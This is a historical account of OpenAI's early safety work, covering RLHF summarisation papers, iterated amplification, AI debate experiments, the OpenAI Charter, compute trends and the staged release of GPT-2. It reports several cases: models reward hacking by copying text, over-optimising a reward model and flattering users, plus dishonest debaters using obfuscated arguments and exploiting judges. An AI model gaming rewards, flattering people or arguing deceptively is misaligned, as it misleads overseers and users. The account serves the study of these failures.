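By 2018 the safety team was applying the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Labellers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four possible outputs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained GPT-2 to produce text that the reward model scored more highly.

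A language model can find strange ways to please a reward model, so the team subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text. If $r$ is the reward model's score for a text, $\pi$ is the probability that the new model gives the text and $\rho$ is the probability that the original gave it, then the full reward is

$$R = r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

where the researchers choose $\beta$. For summaries of posts on the website Reddit they set it to 0.03. If training makes a summary a billion times more likely than before, the penalty is 0.03 × 20.7, or about 0.62. The scores of ordinary outputs typically differ by about 1, so the model still has a lot of freedom. Without a penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text produced phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

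The method worked well for style. Labellers preferred a model trained on only 5,000 comparisons over the original 88% of the time when the aim was to sound happy, and 86% of the time when it was to describe things vividly. Using 20,000 comparisons made almost no further difference.

Training models to summarise text was harder. The team collected 60,000 comparisons each for Reddit posts and news articles. The results looked too good, because labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% of the time on news.

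The model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, though it skipped introductions such as "hello". It did slightly worse than a rule that copies the first three sentences of every text. But copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

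Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. They also suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. When picking one of four outputs, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement. The system had learned what the labellers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted, a form of reward hacking in which the reward comes from human judgements instead of a formula.

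In another case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people liked least. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt a production line.

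### Better summaries, and a limit

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the copying. Christiano led their team, which OpenAI then called Reflection. They used larger GPT-3-style models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, but most of their changes were to how they collected human judgements. They gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. They also gathered comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made bad work easier to catch.

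This time the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries.

Beating Reddit users' summaries of their own posts is a modest achievement, because those users are not professional editors. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. Most of the improvement remained after an adjustment for length, with people still choosing the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

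The team's most important finding for safety was that training a model too hard to score well with a reward model can make its output worse. The researchers trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from ordinary text, and asked people to judge the summaries they produced. The summaries improved at first, but with further training they got worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

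*Concrete Problems* had described this danger four years earlier as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. It had also warned that a reward function learned from data might be especially easy to exploit. The penalty keeps the model in the range where the reward model is reliable, but researchers can only find that range by collecting more human judgements.

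The reward model also had a milder bias towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

The method was also expensive. The larger model needed about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid labour. Because of this expense, Stiennon and colleagues could not put the same effort into having people write excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Their experiment shows that learning from comparisons beat imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time.

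### Where the ideas came from

The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The OpenAI Foundation has praised Christiano's "foundational work" on it. This is fair if it means he helped make the method work on modern systems, but he and his colleagues took most of its components from other people, which they acknowledge in their papers.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for turning comparisons into scores in 1952. By 2012, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had developed what the 2017 paper calls "the same basic approach", though they worked on much simpler tasks and asked people to compare whole performances. The 2017 team used short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human effort. Its way of asking for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by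 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had tested their idea on simulated people. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had been training agents on live human feedback since 2009. The penalty for drifting from ordinary text came from Natasha Jaques and her colleagues.

DeepMind employed half of the 2017 paper's authors, and researchers there had made Atari games a standard test for this kind of agent. In 2018, Leike, Legg, Amodei and others published a follow-up that gave Atari agents human demonstrations as well as comparisons. The same year, Leike, Martic, Legg and three others set out a research programme for aligning AI systems through reward models. OpenAI's summarisation team later cited that programme as a reference on reward learning, but traced its own way of modelling rewards to older work on ranking, which others had applied to search results.

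Christiano had been thinking about the problem before he worked full-time at OpenAI, and in 2015 he was writing a blog called *AI Control*. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues say that their discussion of agents that rarely see their reward "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of them, which they link to on that blog. The essay therefore very probably supplied the central idea of scalable oversight in the paper, which is to use a small amount of careful human judgement where it teaches the system most. The same passage cites an earlier precedent, a 2014 robotics paper in which researchers trained a reward model on human feedback.

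Christiano may have chosen this problem because of his concerns about safety, but the mathematics did not come from those concerns. He and his colleagues scaled the work up, moving from simple robots to agents with large neural networks and then to language models. They kept at it for several years, despite some embarrassing results.

Others might well have done the same without OpenAI's safety team. In 2019 Florian Böhm and his colleagues independently trained a reward function on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, then used it to train a system to summarise. Ziegler's team described this as concurrent work at a smaller computational scale. The method would have been harder to try on models as large as OpenAI's. Even the safety researchers relied on colleagues, including Ben Mann and Tom Brown, who also worked on GPT-3, to train the underlying models for the 2020 summaries.

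### What the team thought it was for

In 2017, Christiano and his co-authors hoped that their method would let powerful systems serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". A year later, Ziegler said the safety team did not expect to write down a perfect goal for an AI system, because people care about too many things and a powerful system would exploit any loophole. The team planned to learn the goal from large amounts of human feedback. He said "really we should be done" if the team could define the right objective and train a system to pursue it reliably.

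The later copied summaries show that what people reward under particular instructions and time pressure may differ from what they would want after careful thought. The method also works only if people can tell which output is better. Stiennon's team particularly wanted to extend it to tasks where they can't, and Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had already proposed amplification and debate for this purpose.

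The researchers stated more than one motive. Ziegler's team called its work important for both safety and capability, since a dialogue system is hard to train without human judgements of its replies. Stiennon's team said that long-term worries about misaligned AI had partly motivated its research. It argued that a false summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that mistakes by more powerful systems would probably be subtler and more dangerous. It also warned that the technique could train a model to manipulate people, and said that researchers shouldn't decide alone what counts as good behaviour when people disagree.

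This suggests that safety was a sincere motive, but not that effective altruism was its source. Amodei, Christiano and Ziegler had documented links to the movement, but many of their co-authors did not. A researcher with no interest in existential risk could have wanted better summaries for practical reasons.

OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and people still argue about whether this hastened commercial AI. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls RLHF "complex and often unstable" and offers a simpler alternative that trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Learning from approval can still encourage flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed a new reward signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

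## How did the team hope to supervise systems more capable than people?

In 2018, OpenAI's safety researchers published two proposals for getting reliable judgements on tasks that are hard for people to evaluate. A labeller can see in a few seconds whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, but not whether a plan for a city's transport network will work well for thirty years. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner.

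Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Training an AI system on the outcomes of its decisions would be very slow if, for example, each transport decision took ten years to assess. Developers therefore tend to train on something they can measure now, such as user satisfaction, which leaves room for reward hacking.

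### Splitting a question into parts

Iterated amplification relies on a person who can't answer a hard question but can break it into easier ones. To compare two transport plans, she might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. She can split these questions further, for example by asking which groups of passengers each plan would serve badly. Training then repeats a cycle:

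1. The person splits a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current AI system answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question, using her own values to weigh one consideration against another.
4. The system learns to give the combined answer directly, without splitting the question.
5. The improved system supplies the copies for the next round.

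At first the copies answer at random, so the system can learn only what the person can answer without help. Once it has learned those answers, she can use them to build slightly better ones. A second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and it does most of this work for her.

One of the paper's test tasks shows how the improvement builds up. A rule sends each of 64 positions to a new one, and the system must say where a position ends up after many steps. Take a smaller rule that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 back to 1. To find where 1 ends up after four steps, ask where it is after two steps (5), then where 5 is after another two (4). If σ stands for the rule, the general recipe for an even number of steps is

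$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

Once the system can answer four-step questions directly, it can answer an eight-step question by answering two four-step ones. Five doublings take it from one-step questions to 32-step questions.

Mistakes build up in the same way. If two-step answers were right 99% of the time and nothing corrected the errors, 32-step answers would be right only about 85% of the time (0.99 to the power of 16). Still, the system learned this task and four others, including finding the shortest route through a network, almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The system used about twice as much computing per question as ordinary training.

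No people took part in these experiments. A short program split the problems into parts, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether people could do the same for messy real problems. They had shown that training can stay stable when a system learns from answers that its own earlier versions helped to produce.

To argue that the method could work on real problems, they compared it to human organisations, which often do better than any one member. Copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no careers or rivalries to manage. The teamwork can also be very inefficient and still be useful, because the system can learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one.

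### Two systems argue before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed debate a few months earlier. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each system only for winning. Neither has to defend a false answer, and both may give the same one.

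Suppose two systems are debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge has heard almost nothing about beaches, prices or the weather, but a skilled opponent would have raised those points if they had been enough to win. A short debate can therefore let the judge decide without hearing a huge number of possible arguments.

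This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They supported the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains problems that an efficient program can solve. NP contains problems whose solutions an efficient program can check, as one can check a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

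In the analogy, P corresponds to tasks people can demonstrate, and NP to tasks they can only judge, like the backflip. Irving and colleagues pointed out that an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching two perfect players debate.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, and the judge can only add and check whether one number is prime. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is true, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob picks the second half, and Alice must split that half too. After at most seven splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. For a range of a billion numbers, about thirty splits would be enough.

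People are less reliable than the judge in this example, and few real disputes divide so neatly. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the mathematics was only an analogy. They ran one small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few light-coloured pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest player got credit for a picture only if it could win against all nine false digits.

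| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy if the liar need not commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Debate helped a great deal, mainly because the liar had to commit to a story at the start. The players were search programs that tried thousands of moves against the judge, so the experiment shows that honesty is an advantage when both sides play very well, but not that AI systems would learn to play this way.

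The debaters could see the whole picture, but the judge could not. The researchers wanted to know whether a weak judge could supervise a better thinker. In 2018 they had few AI systems that thought better than people, so they used debaters that knew more than the judge.

### Are people good enough judges?

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues worried that debate might fail because people believe what they want to hear. If one system opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may never change her mind. Irving took up this problem with Amanda Askell, the philosopher on OpenAI's policy team, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that debate would amplify whatever care or prejudice the judge brought to it. A fairly careful judge would reach conclusions she could not have reached alone, while a prejudiced one would reward the system that confirmed her prejudices.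 They suspected that a threshold of ability separated these outcomes, but did not know which side most people were on.

AI systems of the time could not hold a proper debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using people as both the debaters and the judge. Two experts would argue about a question in their field, one of them lying, before a judge who knew nothing about it. Experimenters would need questions with known answers and plausible wrong ones, and would have to remove clues that an AI system would not give, such as a liar's hesitation. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who consistently outperform professionals.

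In one of the researchers' own informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson judging misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so they could not correct it. The researchers let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

In their announcement on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell said the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions, mostly from a book called *Thinking Physics*. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes these experiments as small and aimed at finding the limits of debate between very good players.

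Barnes and Christiano found a serious problem with debate, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains, the dishonest side could build a long, complicated argument that the honest side had no short way to refute. If a hundred-step proof contains a mistake, for example, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the bad step. The judge then sees a detailed case on one side and only a denial on the other. This problem directly challenges the claim, which Christiano had helped to make, that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

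### Does the hard part hide in the teamwork?

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known objection to amplification in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a response to Christiano's informal writing on the idea. He argued that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole.

Yudkowsky drew a comparison with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols to produce fluent replies. Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the man would have no say in what it ordered at a restaurant. In the same way, thousands of AI copies might each answer a small question honestly while carrying out a larger plan that none of them could see or object to.

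He also asked how such a team could invent something that no member could understand. Suppose each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stops. He could not see how any number of them would invent an optimisation technique that depends on calculus, unless they were blindly running a cleverer program. Their good intentions would then not protect against that program.

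Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. But he replied that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens", because it comes from particular pressures in the way a system pursues its goals. He wanted to start with weak systems free of those pressures, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing the pressures, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it by experiment. He also thought that MIRI's more abstract research would run into most of the same difficulties.

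Yudkowsky's second worry was about imitation. An AI system that copied a good person exactly would be as trustworthy as that person, but exact copying may be harder than outperforming her. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games an expert could not tell from his. Christiano accepted this too, and did not plan to rely on perfect copies. He said his approach needed two further advances: a way for a stronger system to inspect a weaker one's reasoning, and a way to prevent rare but catastrophic mistakes.

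The 2018 experiments could not settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because the program that split the questions already contained a complete method for solving each task. Christiano's reply therefore describes what a solution would have to do without showing that one exists. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, sided with Yudkowsky in *What just happened?* (2026). He wrote that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies. He knew of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising stronger systems, and said that neither got very far. He also argued that the team's engineering had little to do with its theories.

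For all his doubts, Yudkowsky found the proposal exciting and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

### What came from the existential-risk community

The existential-risk community's link to this agenda is easier to document than its link to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano had been active since 2010 on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and was doing significant alignment research by 2013, according to Ngo. Some of that research was in MIRI's field, the mathematics of idealised reasoners. The amplification paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the concern that a gap between what we measure and what we want could make powerful AI dangerous. Askell presented the case for social scientists at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in March 2019.

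The team's methods drew on existing techniques. Amplification closely resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in which a slow search finds better moves and a neural network learns to pick them quickly. The important difference is that amplification has no game score to learn from, only the person's judgement. The theorem behind debate is a textbook result.

The effective altruism community's main contribution was probably to raise the question of how to supervise such systems. A company that wanted a better product in 2018 had good reason to collect human ratings of summaries, but little reason to study arguments between machines that could not yet hold a conversation. People who expected AI to overtake human judges had a reason to study them, and several of these people worked on OpenAI's safety team. This is an inference from the timing, and it applies less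 well to Irving, whose ties to the movement are not documented here.

### What happened when AI systems could argue

Researchers have since tested debate with capable AI systems, usually comparing it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary human feedback, where a person hears from only one system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a worrying result from 2024 in which judges agreed with the adviser more often and became less accurate as the adviser became more capable.

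Debate beat consultancy in early tests where the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. The digit experiment had also given debaters information hidden from the judge. But when judges could see all the material, debate did not consistently do better than letting them answer alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger AI system solve programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judge whether each solution was correct. A critic, another copy of the stronger system, could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 compared with consultancy, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

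The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. The three acknowledged that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which long exchanges allow a weak judge to settle very hard questions. But rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment did not cover.

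Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) partly answered Irving and Askell's question in the largest recent test with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 participants across five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement.

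This rise is encouraging but modest. Random guessing after the debate would score 50%, so more than half of the rise could in principle have come from people abandoning wrong beliefs without finding the right ones. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Groups of judges with unequally weighted votes did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Irving and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018.

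Results with AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Developers would like AI judges to do most of the judging because human judges are slow and expensive.

Training systems through debate, as the 2018 paper proposed, has only recently become practical. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a format in which one system proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies. Carro and colleagues call the result the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI judge's ratings. Another experiment that year improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

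None of these judges faced a system far more capable than themselves, the situation that worried Christiano and Irving. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured how well supervision works as the gap in ability widens. Debate had the highest success rate of the four kinds of contest the study tested, but supervisors succeeded less often in all four as the systems they oversaw grew stronger.

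## How did the policy team change what OpenAI promised and published?

In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk agreed privately that OpenAI would eventually have to share less of its science. OpenAI told the public the same thing in April 2018. In February 2019 it announced a language model, GPT-2, and held back the full version for nine months. The policy team and its colleagues at Oxford and Cambridge supplied much of the reasoning and most of the procedure for this caution, though they borrowed heavily from computer security. OpenAI soon also had commercial reasons to keep its models private.

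### The case for publishing less

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm, and how to stop them. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and was published a year later, when Miles Brundage still listed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as his affiliation. The best-known early document of OpenAI's policy team therefore came partly from FHI.

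Seven of the 26 authors were at FHI and four at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Helen Toner was at Open Philanthropy, and Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI. The other eleven included a digital-rights campaigner from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two researchers from the security company Endgame, and two from the think tank CNAS. The authors listed themselves in order of contribution, with Clark third, Toner fourth, Page 23rd and Amodei last, so Clark apparently did most of OpenAI's share of the work.

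Despite these affiliations, the report has little to do with human extinction. Brundage and colleagues considered only technologies that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and they left out accidents and races between developers. One of their main examples was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. Writing these messages takes time, so fraudsters must choose between sending a few convincing ones and many crude ones. AI could let them send many convincing ones. The report applies similar reasoning to drone attacks and propaganda.

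Machine-learning researchers at the time published almost everything, often including their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether they should delay or withhold some results, and suggested four possibilities to investigate:

- assessing the risks of certain kinds of research before publishing it;
- "central access", in which customers use a system over the internet without receiving a copy;
- sharing some results only with organisations that meet standards of security and ethics;
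- borrowing rules from other fields whose discoveries can help or harm, such as biotechnology.

They posed these as questions because they thought openness had clear benefits, such as letting researchers build on one another's work. They also doubted that secrecy would be enough, since not everyone would comply and a well-funded attacker could steal the code. They warned that companies might use the fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy really meant to beat competitors.

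Scott Alexander and Nick Bostrom had already questioned openness, but Alexander's argument depended on the chance that AI would suddenly become superhuman. People who found that idea absurd could still worry about phishing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote, had similarly given them reasons to worry about accidents. OpenAI tried the first three of the four suggestions within about two years.

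### A promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. It said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so.

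The Charter has four principles. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid helping anyone concentrate power unduly. Under "long-term safety", it promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. "Technical leadership" meant staying at the cutting edge, because OpenAI thought advocating safety and good policy would not be enough alone. "Cooperative orientation" meant working with other institutions and providing public goods.

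The most unusual promise, listed under long-term safety, is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

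The promise left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would judge how close a rival was and whether the rival cared enough about safety, and companies seldom rate their competitors highly on either. The promise would not apply if OpenAI believed it was level with the other project or slightly ahead. OpenAI also left the details to case-by-case agreements. Still, a laboratory that wanted only to win would have had no reason to publish such a promise, and it gave critics and employees something to hold OpenAI to.

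People who studied existential risk commonly worried about a race. Alexander's story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral describes such a race, and Brundage and colleagues cited research by Stuart Armstrong of FHI when they mentioned a "race to the bottom" on safety. The clause therefore probably came from that circle, but no draft or memo has surfaced to prove it.

OpenAI credited the Charter to two years of refining its strategy, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. In a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026, people close to the two companies' leaders said Amodei was annoyed when Greg Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast, because Brockman had contributed less to it than Amodei had. If this is right, Amodei, a senior researcher with documented ties to effective altruism, had a substantial part in the Charter. But the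 account comes from a quarrel over credit, and it doesn't show who proposed which clause.

The article also describes a presentation to OpenAI's leaders in autumn 2017. An ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate other AI companies, and eventually act as a link between them and the American government. The adviser was probably Page, who held that title. The "cooperative orientation" principle resembles a milder version of this plan.

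Under the same principle, OpenAI wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. Putting this in the Charter warned outsiders and gave OpenAI's policy staff a text to cite when they wanted to withhold research. The Charter does not mention that OpenAI might also publish less to make money.

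### Measuring the growth of AI

Nine days after OpenAI published the Charter, Jack Clark told a congressional subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) that he would concentrate on ethics, work, and measuring and forecasting AI. A month later, OpenAI published a measurement that forecasters still cite.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates how much computing ("compute") developers used to train the best-known AI systems. The amount used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It would have grown only sevenfold under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips improve twofold about every two years. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) credits the paper to Amodei and Danny Hernandez and quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months from the original version.

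Amodei and Hernandez measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day, or about 10²⁰ operations. For some systems they counted the operations directly. For others they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training, and a guess at how much of the chips' capacity the developers used. The two methods gave similar results for AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in 2012, which ran on two chips for five or six days. Counting operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and multiplying from the chips and training time gives 0.0058.

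The doubling time follows from the total growth:

$$\log_2 300{,}000 \approx 18.2 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 18.2 \times 3.4 \approx 62 \text{ months}$$

Amodei and Hernandez expected individual estimates to be within a factor of two or three of the truth. Even if the growth over those 62 months were anywhere from 100,000-fold to 900,000-fold, the doubling time would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months. The choice of systems probably matters more, since the last point on the line was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which used an extraordinary amount of computing power.

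People who worried about the long term cared about this because they were most uncertain about when transformative AI would arrive. They could estimate compute, unlike the quality of researchers' ideas, and more compute seemed to lead predictably to better results in many areas. Amodei and Hernandez thought that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse immediately. In their acknowledgements, they thanked Page, Clark, Geoffrey Irving and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts to study when advanced AI might arrive. AI Impacts published a page about the result the next day.

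Its guest writers were more cautious. Carey (2018) pointed out that experiments would quickly become unaffordable if they kept growing so fast. Amodei and Hernandez put the hardware for the largest runs in the single-digit millions of dollars and the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion, and concluded that absolute limits were "far away". But going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes fewer than 18 doublings, so unless chips became much cheaper, the largest runs would need the world's entire yearly hardware budget in about five years.

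Another essay on the AI Impacts site warned against taking the data as evidence that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon. It compared AI with drug development, where spending has grown exponentially but progress has stayed roughly steady. If six years of progress had needed 300,000 times as much compute, each advance was becoming very expensive. The data showed how fast compute had grown, but not how much progress further growth would bring. Hernandez commented on a draft of the essay, so OpenAI's forecasters evidently took the objection seriously.

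### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs, which earlier programs mostly could not. OpenAI had trained four versions but published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse.

OpenAI then released the other versions in order of size, an approach it called staged release (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

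| 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of all four versions |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Larger versions generally wrote better, so it was safer to release a smaller one first. OpenAI could watch how people used it before deciding whether to release the next. The delay also gave other researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become "a little more" wary of what they read.

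Clark, Brundage and Amanda Askell explained the decision on the 80,000 Hours podcast on the day of the announcement. Brundage said that researchers had withheld models and code before, but that it was new to do so explicitly because of misuse and to announce the reasons so that people could debate them, as OpenAI had. He hoped other laboratories would make this a norm. He was impressed by GPT-2's speed as well as the quality of its writing, because a program could flood a website with coherent text by producing it faster than any person.

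Askell defended OpenAI by arguing that it had been honest. It was not comfortable releasing the model, said so, and explained its thinking, so people who disagreed could see how it had reached the decision.

### What nine months of watching revealed

The policy staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They sorted possible culprits into three groups: unskilled people with few resources, competent programmers who might build a tool for spam, and well-funded professionals such as state hackers. They found some discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of machine learning, and by mid-May they had mostly lost interest.

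This is good evidence about the first two groups but almost none about the third. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models, but they admitted that state hackers are notoriously hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them.

OpenAI also gave four outside institutions early access, in most cases to the larger versions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave it the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each version, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article.

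A propagandist who wanted thousands of stories could not sort them all by hand, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with an automatic filter. With the filter, the largest version was only slightly better than the next largest, and mainly in its best stories rather than its typical ones. They also found that readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away and judged the story by how plausible it felt. These results support OpenAI's decision to release the last version once the third was out, because the last version added little, and they suggest that most of any danger was already present by August.

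Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism got the most worrying result. They trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it soon produced text consistent with each ideology. This extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch, though the detector still flagged a small percentage of it. Because the detector almost never flagged human writing by mistake, even one or two flagged messages in a hundred from a network of accounts would be reason enough to suspect the network.

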